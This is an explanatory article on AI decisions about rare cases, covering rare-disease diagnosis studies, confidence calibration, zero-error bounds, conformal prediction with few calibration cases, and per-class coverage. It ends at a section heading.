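# AI decisions about rare and unprecedented cases: calibrating confidence, deferring to experts and refusing to act

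## Rare cases, missing outcomes and the choices open to an AI system

An AI system that makes decisions, or advises the people who make them, learns from past cases. Some kinds of case are so rare that few or no examples are available, such as a disease known in a few dozen people, a flood larger than any on record, or a city-wide blackout that robotaxis have to drive through. These kinds of case are called the tail. Statisticians and computer scientists have built several methods for keeping decisions in the tail safe. Some test how far a system's stated confidence can be trusted. Others let the system list several possible answers, give no answer, flag a case as a new kind, or pass it to a person. Nearly all of these methods need past cases with known answers, which are scarce in the tail.

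Brendon Paradis began to lose his sight in his mid-20s and was blind by 37. Doctor after doctor could not explain why. The explanation came in 2019 through his young son, Keegan. A routine exam had found mild inflammation in Keegan's eyes, and his specialists referred him to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a research programme that the US National Institutes of Health funds for patients whom ordinary medicine has failed to diagnose. Keegan and his father both had ROSAH syndrome, an inherited inflammatory disease that damages the retina and the optic nerve. Fewer than 70 people worldwide have ever been diagnosed with it, according to *Solving Medicine's Most Elusive Mysteries* (Pesheva, 2025).

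Most patients who apply to the network never get such an answer. According to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network's *Quarterly Report Summer 2026* (2026), it had received 8,967 cases by the end of June 2026 and evaluated 3,334 people in person or by video. It had diagnosed 30% of those it evaluated. That figure slightly overstates its success, because the network counts a patient as diagnosed even when a DNA variant explains only part of the symptoms, as *Prevalence of Individuals With Multiple Diagnosed Genetic Diseases* notes. For about 70% of the people evaluated, then, there is no known diagnosis to check a computer's guess against.

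Even the rare cases that are eventually diagnosed are difficult. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) gave two language models the intake summaries of 90 of the network's patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and asked for ranked lists of possible diseases. Half of these patients had shown symptoms before they were eight months old, and the median time from first symptom to the end of the evaluation was 7.6 years. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the exact final diagnosis for 12 of the 90 patients (13.3%), and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, listed it for 9 (10.0%). The network's own physicians had named it for 5 (5.6%) in their earlier clinical review.

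Shyr and colleagues could include only patients with a final diagnosis, because they needed one to score the lists. The reported rates therefore apply only to the minority of patients who receive a diagnosis. The models' lead over the physicians is also less certain than it looks. The statistical test that favoured GPT-4o treated the physicians' 5.6% as exact, although it rests on five patients. The interval method that the study uses for the models would give the physicians a range of 2.4% to 12.4%. Both models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have followed, but better models alone don't provide the missing diagnoses needed to score the other patients.

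### Few examples, no example, no outcome

Three difficulties are tangled together in a case like Brendon Paradis's, and they need different remedies.

An AI system may have few examples of a kind of case to learn from. *Immune function analysis in a pediatric patient* counts about 70 reported cases of ROSAH syndrome and four mutations that cause it, one of which accounts for most of the patients. Symptoms also vary widely. Kozycki, Kodati and colleagues (2022), in *Gain-of-function mutations in ALPK1 cause an NF-κB-mediated autoinflammatory disease*, describe a woman whose doctors first diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and a boy blind in one eye by age seven whose father, at 42, had no visual deficit. A system that learned the disease from five patients could easily have an unrepresentative sample.

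Accuracy seems to fall as diseases get rarer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 15 studies. The systems ranked the right disease first in 52.0% of cases on a benchmark where 29% of the diseases were ultra-rare (affecting fewer than one person in a million), and in 21.7% of cases on one where 53% were. Rarity can't be the only factor, because the systems scored only 16–20% on a third benchmark where about 30% of the diseases were ultra-rare. That benchmark had one patient per disease, while the first often had several. Nguyen and colleagues also judged every result to be at high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases may have been in the models' training data.

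Having no example at all is worse, and different in kind. The network has described 97 new conditions that a system could not have learned to name from earlier patients, however many it studied. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of missing examples more cleanly with MINT, a language model fine-tuned for rare-disease diagnosis. It ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of outside cases when the disease had appeared in its training set, and in 7.0% when it had not. A model that consulted reference material did better on the unseen diseases, at 13.8%, so written knowledge can partly make up for missing examples. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* also supports this. On 5,213 published case reports, the best of seven language models ranked the right disease first 23.6% of the time, against 35.5% for Exomiser, an older program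 that matches a patient's coded symptoms to known diseases and genes. Neither consulting reference material nor matching symptoms to known diseases helps with a disease that nobody has yet described.

The remaining difficulty is getting outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards what the right answer was or how a decision turned out. In rare disease, this can take decades. A patient named Kyra began to lose muscle strength at nine and was diagnosed with a form of myofibrillar myopathy a week before her 28th birthday. *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (Anthony, 2026) reports that a charity for the disease counts 60 published cases. Kyra's was one of 376 unsolved cases that researchers re-examined with an OpenAI reasoning model, o3 Deep Research. *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (OpenAI, 2026) reports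 18 confirmed diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made elsewhere but had never reached the record the team was reading.

Feedback can also be wrong. Doctors had misdiagnosed the vision loss of Brendon Paradis's father as retinitis pigmentosa, and a system trained on that family's files would have learned the error as fact. Researchers sometimes have to use a best guess as the correct answer. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested an AI on 72 of the network's cases. The network's evaluation had produced a diagnosis for 26 of them, and the answer key for the other 46 was a diagnosis that someone had suggested after reading the records.

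Rarity and missing outcomes don't always occur together. A record flood has no precedent, yet everyone learns within days whether the forecast was right. A common complaint may have thousands of precedents, yet doctors may get no feedback if patients who get better never return to report it.

### Confidence that means what it says

In the study that produced Kyra's diagnosis, the model gave each of its proposals a confidence score. On a set of already solved cases, the scores averaged 85.6 where the model was consistently right and 42.1 where its answer was wrong or unknown. The scores are useful for deciding which proposals an expert should read first, but OpenAI warned that they were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right.

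A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. A model that gives 85% confidence to every right answer and 42% to every wrong one separates right from wrong perfectly but is badly calibrated, because all of its 85% answers are right and none of its 42% answers are. A system can also be calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on rare cases. For example, it might give 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, 950 about common diseases and 50 about rare ones. If 790 of the common answers and 10 of the rare ones are right, the total is 800 and the system looks perfectly calibrated, even though only 20% of its answers about rare diseases are right.

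To check or repair this, engineers keep some labelled cases, called calibration cases, out of training and use them to set a threshold, such as the score above which the system may answer. A system usually does better on cases it has learned from, so a threshold set on those would be too lax.

A threshold set on old cases is only reliable for new ones if the two are statistically alike. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. If today's patient were shuffled in among the calibration cases, nobody could tell from the statistics which case was new.

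Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or calibrated on and those it now meets, and it breaks exchangeability. Nguyen and colleagues describe RareSeek, a diagnostic model that put the right disease first in 68.4% of cases from the institution whose data it was trained on, and in 39.2% on an independent benchmark. The study of 376 unsolved cases also involves a shift, because the team had tuned its workflow on solved cases. In one set of solved cases, the model found the correct gene and variant in 48 of 51, or 94%. The rate is likely to be lower among patients whom specialists had already failed to diagnose, some of whom may not have a single-gene disease at all. A score of 85 may also not mean the same thing for the unsolved cases as it did for the solved ones.

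### Five things a system can do

The obvious choice for an AI system is to give one answer, such as naming a disease, forecasting a water level or deciding to drive on. When the evidence does not point to one answer, the system can give several. A prediction set is a list or range of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A doctor's list of candidate diagnoses looks similar but has no such probability attached.

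A system can also ask for more information. Shyr and colleagues prompted the model to list suspected diseases and recommend, for each one, a next step that would help confirm it or rule it out. In medicine this is often the best option, since a genetic test may settle a question that further reasoning about the existing record cannot. A robotaxi at a dark junction has less time to gather information.

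Deferral means passing the decision to a person or to another system. In the study of 376 cases, the team deferred every one. At least two team members reviewed each candidate, a certified laboratory had to confirm the variant, and physicians made the diagnosis. Deferral works when experts are available and know more than the machine. For a disease with 60 published cases, it is far from certain that they know more.

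The last choice is refusal to act, which means keeping to a default action, such as stopping or not treating, because no available decision is trusted. It differs from abstention, which is only giving no answer. If a diagnostic program abstains, the patient's treatment is still undecided. A car that abstains is still on the road, and stopping there is a decision with its own dangers. In Live Science's *'The right diagnosis is unbelievably powerful'*, the geneticist Ada Hamosh says that any medicine prescribed without a diagnosis has a one in three chance of helping, a one in three chance of having no effect and a one in three chance of harming the patient. On those odds, not treating looks reasonable unless the disease is destroying something in the meantime, as it did with Brendon Paradis's eyes.

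The word "coverage" has two meanings in the research on these choices. In work on prediction sets, it is the share of cases whose set contains the true answer. In work on selective prediction, where a system answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold, many papers use "coverage" for the share of cases the system answers. Here, "coverage" always has the first meaning, and "answer rate" means the share of cases answered.

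In the Vanderbilt study, the prompt asked for a list for every patient, so the answer rate was 100%. If each list counts as a crude prediction set, GPT-4o's coverage was 13.3%. A paper could report either figure as "coverage", so the same results could look excellent or very poor.

### What a clean record proves

If a system has handled ten cases of some rare kind and got all ten right, we still can't conclude that it rarely makes mistakes on such cases.

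Let *p* be the system's true error rate on this kind of case, and suppose the cases are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting one case right is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high error rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the question is how high *p* can go before a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving gives

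*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

| Cases, all answered correctly | The error rate may still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A system that gets one case in four wrong could thus still get ten out of ten right. Surgeons have a shortcut for the same calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend using 3/*n* as the maximum risk of a complication that has not yet happened in *n* patients, provided *n* is above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At *n* = 10 the shortcut gives 30%, which is a bit too high.

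The more familiar way of computing error bars fails completely here. It takes the observed error rate, *r*, and computes a standard error of √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). With no errors *r* is zero, so the standard error is zero as well, and the formula implies perfect certainty after ten cases, or after two. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, make this complaint about tests of language models and show that the trouble extends beyond clean records. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They prefer other methods to the exact one, which they find too wide in general. For a safety claim, erring on the wide side is the better fault. (Software that reports a two-sided exact interval gives 31% for ten clean cases instead of 26%, because it reserves half of the 5% for the other end.)

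If a system correctly diagnosed all 70 or so known ROSAH patients, and they were all independent, the bound would still allow an error rate of 4%. Nobody can show a 1% error rate from ROSAH patients alone, because that would take 300 of them. Pooling ROSAH with other diseases adds patients, but the bound then applies to the average error rate across the pool, which could be 1% even if the system got one rare disease wrong every time.

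Only cases with a known outcome count towards *n*. At the network's rate of 30%, 300 decisions yield 90 known outcomes, so the limit rises from 1% to 3.3%. Even the 3.3% limit assumes that the known outcomes are a representative sample of all outcomes. Often they aren't, because the decision itself can determine whether anyone learns the outcome (the problem of selective labels).

### Relatives and shared hospitals

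The assumption most likely to fail is that cases are independent. The 27 patients in the ROSAH cohort that Kozycki and colleagues studied came from only about 13 families. Relatives share a mutation and much else, so a system that misreads something peculiar to one family will probably misread the next member in the same way. If it gets the first relative right, the second provides less new evidence than an unrelated patient would. Patients from one hospital also share scanners, laboratories and the writing habits of the same few doctors. All 90 patients in the Vanderbilt study came through a single centre.

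Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of two cases in the same group. When ρ is 0 the cases are independent, and when it is 1 every case in a group turns out the same way. If *n* cases come in groups of *m*, an average taken over them is about as precise as one taken over

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Take 300 clean cases from six hospitals, 50 from each, with a modest ρ of 0.1. The divisor is 5.9, so the 300 are worth about 51, and the limit on the error rate is nearer 6% than 1%. In the ROSAH cohort, complete correlation within families would cut 27 cases to 13 and double the limit from about 10% to 21%. The truth lies somewhere between, since the disease took very different courses even among close relatives.

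A record with no errors can't be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same and there is no variation to show whether errors would have clustered. The usual correction for grouped data adds up products of deviations from the average, which are all zero here. The value of ρ has to come from other data or from judgement. Exchangeability isn't enough to justify the bound, since ten cases that always succeed or fail together are exchangeable but provide only as much information as one case.

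### Five cases and a prior belief

Bayesian statistics offers another way to use a small sample. It starts with a prior, a belief about the error rate held before seeing the cases, and updates that belief with the data. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the convenient prior is a Beta distribution, whose parameters *a* and *b* act as counts of imaginary errors and successes. After *k* errors in *n* real cases, the updated belief is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and its average is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Statisticians call this the Beta-binomial model.

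Three people watch a system get five cases out of five right. The doubter starts with Beta(5, 5), expecting errors half the time with the weight of ten cases. The agnostic starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The enthusiast starts with Beta(1, 19), expecting errors 5% of the time with the weight of 20 cases.

| Starting belief | Expected error rate before | After 5 clean cases | 95% upper limit after 5 | After 300 clean cases |
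|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter, Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 33% | 54% | 1.6% |
| Agnostic, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 14% | 39% | 0.3% |
| Enthusiast, Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4% | 12% | 0.3% |

All three saw the same five cases. If the system may act alone only when its expected error rate is below 5%, the enthusiast would switch it on and the other two wouldn't. The prior has four-fifths of the weight in the enthusiast's estimate, because it counts as 20 imaginary cases against 5 real ones. After 300 cases without an error, all three would switch the system on.

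Choosing a neutral prior does not solve this problem, because supposedly neutral priors give different answers. After five clean cases, the agnostic's Beta(1, 1) gives an expected error rate of 14%, while Beta(0.5, 0.5), which textbooks also recommend as neutral, gives 8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes such conflicts as a reason to build the prior from whatever is known about similar cases. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that using a cautious upper limit as the best estimate in later calculations can lead to bad decisions. That is sound advice for a doctor weighing a treatment, since refusing to act and exaggerating a risk can both do harm. It is harder to follow when the company selling the system is the one favouring an optimistic prior. The zero-error bound is cruder, but it needs no prior, and a sceptical regulator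 can check it with a calculator.

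## Conformal prediction with only a few calibration cases

The zero-error bound applies to a system that gives one answer per case. A system that gives several can be judged by its coverage, which is how often the correct answer is among them. Conformal prediction uses the output of any model to build prediction sets with a chosen coverage. A poor model produces larger sets than a good one, but both reach the chosen coverage on average, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. With very few calibration cases, the sets can become too large to use, or their coverage can fall well below the target without anyone noticing.

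### How split conformal prediction works

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, describe the popular "split" version. It has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* calibration cases that the model has not trained on.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the model's output fits the true answer. For a model that assigns probabilities, a simple score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer.
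3. Choose a tolerable error rate α, such as 10%. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The half-brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer as if it were the true one. The prediction set contains each answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a diagnostic program has nine solved cases to calibrate on, and in those cases it gave the true diseases probabilities of 91%, 84%, 77%, 62%, 55%, 40%, 31%, 18% and 6%. Each case's score is one minus that probability, so the scores run from 0.09 to 0.94. For a 90% set, (9 + 1) × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.94, and the set contains every disease with a probability of at least 6%. For a new patient, the program gives 48% to disease A, 27% to B, 12% to C and 7% to D, and spreads the rest thinly over hundreds of others. The 90% set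 is A, B, C and D. An 80% set uses the eighth score, 0.82, which raises the cut-off to 18% and leaves only A and B.

The guarantee comes from where the new patient's score for the true disease ranks among the *n* calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 places when all the scores are sorted. The set contains the true disease whenever the new score lands in one of the first *k* places, where *k* is the number chosen in step 3, so the chance of coverage is *k*/(*n* + 1). Because *k* is rounded up, this chance is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(*n* + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument does not depend on how the model works or how the scores are distributed.

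With too few calibration cases, the required threshold does not exist. A 95% set from nine cases needs score number ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there are only nine scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every disease the program knows, which makes its coverage 100% but gives the doctor no information. To avoid this, *n* must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 cases for a 90% set, 19 for a 95% set and 99 for a 99% set. The 90 diagnosed patients in the Vanderbilt study would be nine too few for a 99% set. These minimums apply when all diseases share one threshold. A separate threshold for each disease would need that many patients with each disease.

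Splitting the data also leaves the model fewer cases to learn from, because some are set aside for calibration. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, advise against splitting when data are scarce, and test two alternatives on models that approximate slow engineering simulations. Full conformal prediction adds the new case to the data with a trial answer, retrains the model, checks whether the error on the trial answer is in line with the other errors, and repeats this for every trial answer. The other method, jackknife+, trains one model per case, leaving that case out, and uses the errors on the left-out cases. It guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, which is 80% when the target is 90%, although in practice the coverage is usually close to the target. Both methods let the model learn from more of the data, but they don't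 lower the minimum of nine cases, because both still take item number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from a list of *n*.

### Ninety per cent on average

The 90% in the example is an average over all the samples of nine patients a hospital might draw. A hospital draws only one sample, sets one threshold and may then use it for years. If the nine patients happen to be easy to diagnose, the threshold will be too strict and the sets will miss the true disease too often.

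Statisticians know exactly how much the coverage varies from sample to sample. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution, the same family that described beliefs about error rates above. Its parameters are

Beta(*n* + 1 − *l*, *l*), with *l* = ⌊(*n* + 1)α⌋,

where the half-brackets now mean rounding down. To see why, replace each score by its percentile in the whole population of cases. The percentiles of *n* random cases are *n* random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the percentile of the threshold, and sorted random numbers of this kind follow Beta distributions.

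With nine cases and α = 0.1, *l* is 1 and the threshold is the largest score. Coverage is then below 80% only if all nine patients came from the easiest 80% of the population, and the chance of that is 0.8⁹, or 13%. If 1,000 hospitals each calibrated the program on nine patients of their own, their coverage would average 90%, but about 134 would have coverage below 80%, including about 40 below 70%.

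| Calibration cases for a 90% set | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 points | 23% | 13% |
| 30 | 5 points | 15% | 4% |
| 100 | 3 points | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) use the 30-case example in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* to point out that a guarantee about the average doesn't reveal these bad samples. They also show that the Beta distribution is only a reference point when the cases aren't independent. Clustering among the calibration cases changes the distribution, and a shift in the new cases distorts it in a different way.

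Clustering within families could matter a lot for a disease like ROSAH. If relatives always got the same score, the cohort's 27 patients would count as only 13 independent cases. With the largest score as the threshold, the chance that coverage is below 90% for patients from new families would rise from 0.9²⁷, or 6%, to 0.9¹³, or 25%.

### A guarantee for the predictor in use

A guarantee about the one threshold in use would be better for a single hospital or aircraft. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) works out such a guarantee. The intended application is aircraft engineering, where engineers want to know the error of a stress prediction in each region of the structure but have costly data on only a few points in some regions. The user chooses a minimum coverage, such as 90%, and a confidence,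 such as 95%. The method then moves the threshold up the sorted list until the Beta distribution puts at least 95% of its weight above 90% coverage.

With 100 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, the ordinary method uses the 91st smallest score as its threshold. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues found that around 46% of the resulting predictors have a true coverage below 90%, and around 10% are below 86%. By the Beta law, 95% confidence that true coverage is at least 90% requires the 96th smallest score instead. This makes the prediction sets larger and raises average coverage to about 95%.

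With very few calibration cases, even using the largest score as the threshold may not give enough coverage. Its coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9^*n*, so it takes at least 29 cases to bring that probability under 5%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage on average takes only 9.

| Coverage wanted | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence in the predictor in use |
|---|---|---|
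| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

The last column is the zero-error bound again. When the threshold is the largest calibration score, the sets miss none of the calibration cases, so the calibration sample is in effect *n* cases with no errors. A team with fewer than 29 cases can still make a weaker claim. With nine, for example, it can be 95% confident that the coverage is at least 72%.

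Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, reach the same numbers through Bayesian statistics. They consider losses in general, such as a loss of 1 for missing the true answer, or the share of objects in a photograph that the system failed to list. The *n* sorted losses divide the population into *n* + 1 slices of unknown size. Before anyone looks at the loss values, every combination of slice sizes is equally likely (a flat Dirichlet distribution). Snell and Griffiths then assume that every case in a slice has the loss at the slice's upper end, and that every case in the last slice has the largest possible loss. These worst-case assumptions spare them from choosing a prior and give a probability distribution for a cautious estimate of the average loss.

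Keeping the mean of this distribution below the target gives ordinary conformal prediction, while keeping 95% of the distribution below the target gives a guarantee for the predictor in use. For prediction sets, where the only loss is a miss, the second rule is the same as the Beta calculation, so it also needs 29 cases. The Bayesian version is more useful for losses that vary in size.

Snell and Griffiths tested their method on simulated data with ten calibration cases and a target loss of 0.4. Over 10,000 trials, conformal risk control, the ordinary method for graded losses, exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials, and their method did so in 0.11%. The allowed rate was 5%, so their method was much more cautious than it had to be, and its average loss was 0.18, against 0.34 for the ordinary method. On a set of everyday photographs with 1,000 calibration cases, it cut the share of trials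 over the target from 43.76% to 5.11%, while the average prediction set grew only from 2.93 labels to 3.04. The extra assurance therefore required much more added caution with ten cases than with 1,000. The method needs independent cases from an unchanged distribution and a known upper limit on the loss.

### Borrowing from related tasks

When a disease has only a handful of patients, additional calibration cases have to come from elsewhere. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) started this line of work by using data from related tasks that have plenty of it. In medicine, each disease might be one task.

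The system uses related tasks to learn a score that works well after only a few examples of a new task. It also learns to predict the new task's threshold from those few examples. It then measures how far off these predicted thresholds tend to be on other related tasks held out of training, and adds the same correction to every predicted threshold. The correction is just large enough for average coverage to reach the target when the new task is included with the held-out tasks and counted as a complete miss. The old minimum number of cases therefore becomes a minimum number of tasks, and a 95% prediction set needs at least 19 held-out tasks.

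Fisch and colleagues gave the system 16 examples of each of ten new image classes and set a separate threshold for each class. A 95% target requires at least 19 examples, so ordinary conformal prediction returned all ten labels every time. Borrowing reduced the average to 3.80 labels and kept coverage at 95%. In a language task, naming the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, the average set shrank from ten labels to 1.65. In a chemistry task, predicting a molecule's activity from 16 tested molecules, an infinite interval became one 3.44 units wide on a logarithmic scale. The gains were smaller at a 90% target, for which 16 examples are enough. The average image set shrank from 4.22 labels to 2.85.

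The method assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the old ones. That was reasonable for the images, because all the classes came from one collection of 100. It is much less plausible for ultra-rare diseases, because the diseases with enough patients to serve as old tasks are the better-known ones, and the diagnostic systems that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed seemed to do worse as diseases got rarer. The guarantee is also an average over tasks. A program could reach 95% coverage overall while its prediction sets for one disease nearly always missed the correct answer, and that disease would have too few patients to reveal the problem.

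### Synthetic calibration cases

A generative model can produce as many cases as anyone wants, but they may not resemble real ones. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, combine a large synthetic sample with a small real one in a way that limits how far poor synthetic cases can reduce coverage. Their method maps each real score to a synthetic score of similar rank. In practice, this means taking the threshold that the synthetic cases give and, if it falls outside the range between two particular real scores, moving it to the nearer one. The positions of these two scores in the sorted list of real scores depend only on the sample sizes and the user's settings, so the worst-case coverage is known in advance, even if the synthetic cases are useless. As with ordinary conformal prediction, this coverage is an average over real calibration samples.

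The main experiment used 30 classes of photograph, with 15 real and 1,000 synthetic images per class. The real images alone were too few for a 95% coverage target, so every prediction set contained all 30 labels. The synthetic images alone gave small sets, but their coverage was unreliable and fell to 0.6% for the class "admiral". An admiral in this dataset is a butterfly, but the image generator's prompt was just "a photo of a" and the class name, so it probably produced pictures of naval officers. The combined method gave average sets of 2.9 to 7.4 labels, with coverage of 93.6% to 99.4%, depending on the class.

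The synthetic images account for only part of the drop from 30 labels. Most of it came from accepting a coverage floor of 93.75% instead of 95%. With 15 real images and a 95% target, the lower limit on the threshold is the largest real score, which gives an average coverage of 15/16, or 93.75%, without any synthetic images. Ordinary conformal prediction uses the same score when the target is 90%, because ⌈16 × 0.9⌉ is 15. In the results that Bashari and colleagues report for that target, the real images alone gave sets of 2.7 to 6.8 labels with a coverage of 93.2% to 95.3%.

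At the 90% target, the synthetic images shortened the sets further, to between 1.7 and 4.9 labels. But coverage fell below 90% in 23 of the 30 classes, and was 80.4% for Siberian huskies, about the lowest the method allows at this setting. The method did better in a test on US medical spending, where Bashari and colleagues replaced the synthetic data with real people from an earlier survey panel. With 15 people per age group from the newer panel, coverage stayed close to the 90% target.

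The number of real cases, *m*, also limits the floor, which can't exceed *m*/(*m* + 1) unless the set contains every possible answer. With five real patients who have a disease, the floor is at most 83%, however many synthetic patients a model generates. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of error. Its method pools the real and synthetic cases and lets the user choose how much extra error to accept if the synthetic ones are poor.

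A more recent method uses real cases and generates only the labels. In *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, Chen and Li (2026) start with a large pool of real cases without known outcomes and have a specialist model or a general language model label them. The method uses this pool to estimate how uncertainty varies between kinds of case, so it can give hard cases larger prediction sets and easy cases smaller ones. It corrects bias in the synthetic labels using a small sample that also has true labels. On eight numerical prediction benchmarks, the method brought coverage closer to the target for different kinds of case, kept the overall coverage guarantee and made the sets smaller.

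Chen and Li's method could suit a programme like the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, which has thousands of case files but no diagnosis for most of them. The programme would still need some diagnosed patients, because Chen and Li set the final threshold by ordinary conformal prediction on a separate group of cases with trusted labels. For prediction sets with 90% coverage, that group must contain at least nine cases, in addition to those used to correct the synthetic labels.

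## Prediction sets for rare classes

The nine calibration patients behind a 90% prediction set can have any mix of diseases, because the guarantee is an average over everyone the system will see. Common diseases make up most of that average. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary program that reads head scans and lists only common, fairly harmless conditions such as concussion. It never lists bleeding inside the skull.

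Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 960 with concussion and 40 with bleeding, and the program's sets contain the true answer for 890 of the concussion patients and 10 of the patients with bleeding. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but it is 93% for concussion and 25% for bleeding. A program that always listed concussion and nothing else would reach 96% overall and miss every bleed. This can happen because

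overall coverage = Σ (share of cases in class *y*) × (coverage of class *y*).

A system can reach 90% coverage overall while covering none of the cases in a class, or group of classes, that makes up 10% of cases or less.

Class-conditional coverage, which is coverage measured separately for each class, can be very uneven. Ding and colleagues calibrated a classifier on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of everyday things. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. ImageNet has similar numbers of images in each class, so rarity can't explain the difference.

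Coverage can be even lower for rare classes. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used Pl@ntNet-300K, a set of plant photographs with thousands of images of some species but only a handful of many others. With one threshold for all species, overall coverage was 90.7% and the average prediction set contained 1.57 species. But 421 of the 1,081 species had coverage of 50% or less. That count is rough because most species have fewer than ten test photographs. The average coverage across species, a more reliable measure, was only 52.5%.

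### Why no method can cover every individual

Ideally, a patient would get 90% coverage for people exactly like them, but no method can offer this in a useful form without further assumptions. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved this result, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates it for predictions of a number, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure. This version applies when patients' measurements vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike.

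To see why, suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every possible patient, whatever the true relation between measurements and outcomes. For any one patient, we can imagine two worlds. In the first, patients very similar to this one have unremarkable outcomes. The second is identical except that patients with almost exactly the same measurements as this one have some very different outcome. The calibration data almost certainly include nobody that close, so the method gives the same interval in both worlds. To keep its guarantee in the second world, it must include the different outcome at least 90% of the time. That outcome could be any number, so the method must include every number at least 90% of the time, and its intervals have infinite average length. By the same argument, a method that predicts diseases would have to list each disease at least 90% of the time.

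Methods that assume similar patients have similar outcomes reach their target coverage only as the sample grows without limit, so they help little with rare classes, which have few examples.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to provide it is to give everyone a 99.5% prediction set. These sets miss 0.5% of patients, so even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every conceivable subgroup.

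Likewise, if 1 patient in 1,000 has a disease, overall coverage of 99.99% ensures 90% coverage for that disease. Setting a 99.99% threshold requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, of which about ten would have the disease. Ten cases are also just enough to set a separate 90% threshold for the disease.

### A separate threshold for each class

Guarantees are possible for groups fixed in advance, such as men under 25 or people with one particular disease. To get one for every class, a team can run conformal prediction once per class. If class *y* has *n_y* calibration cases, its threshold *q_y* is score number

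⌈(*n_y* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

from those cases alone. The prediction set then contains each class whose score is no higher than its own threshold.

When a class has 50 calibration cases and the coverage target is 90%, the threshold is the 46th smallest score. The class's true coverage then follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution, with a mean of 90.2% and an 11% chance of being below 85%. A finite threshold at the 90% target requires at least nine cases. A class with three cases or none therefore gets an infinite threshold, and the guarantee holds only because the class appears in every prediction set. A team with three cases could instead accept a 75% target, which the largest of the three scores meets on average.

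Prediction sets become very large when each class has its own threshold and many classes are rare. On ImageNet, Ding and colleagues found that separate thresholds gave an average of 354 labels per set with about 10 calibration cases per class, 23 labels with 20 cases and 5.1 labels with 50. A single shared threshold gave an average of 1.9 labels. On Pl@ntNet-300K, separate thresholds kept coverage above 50% for every species, but the average set contained 780 of the 1,081 species.

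### Pooling similar classes

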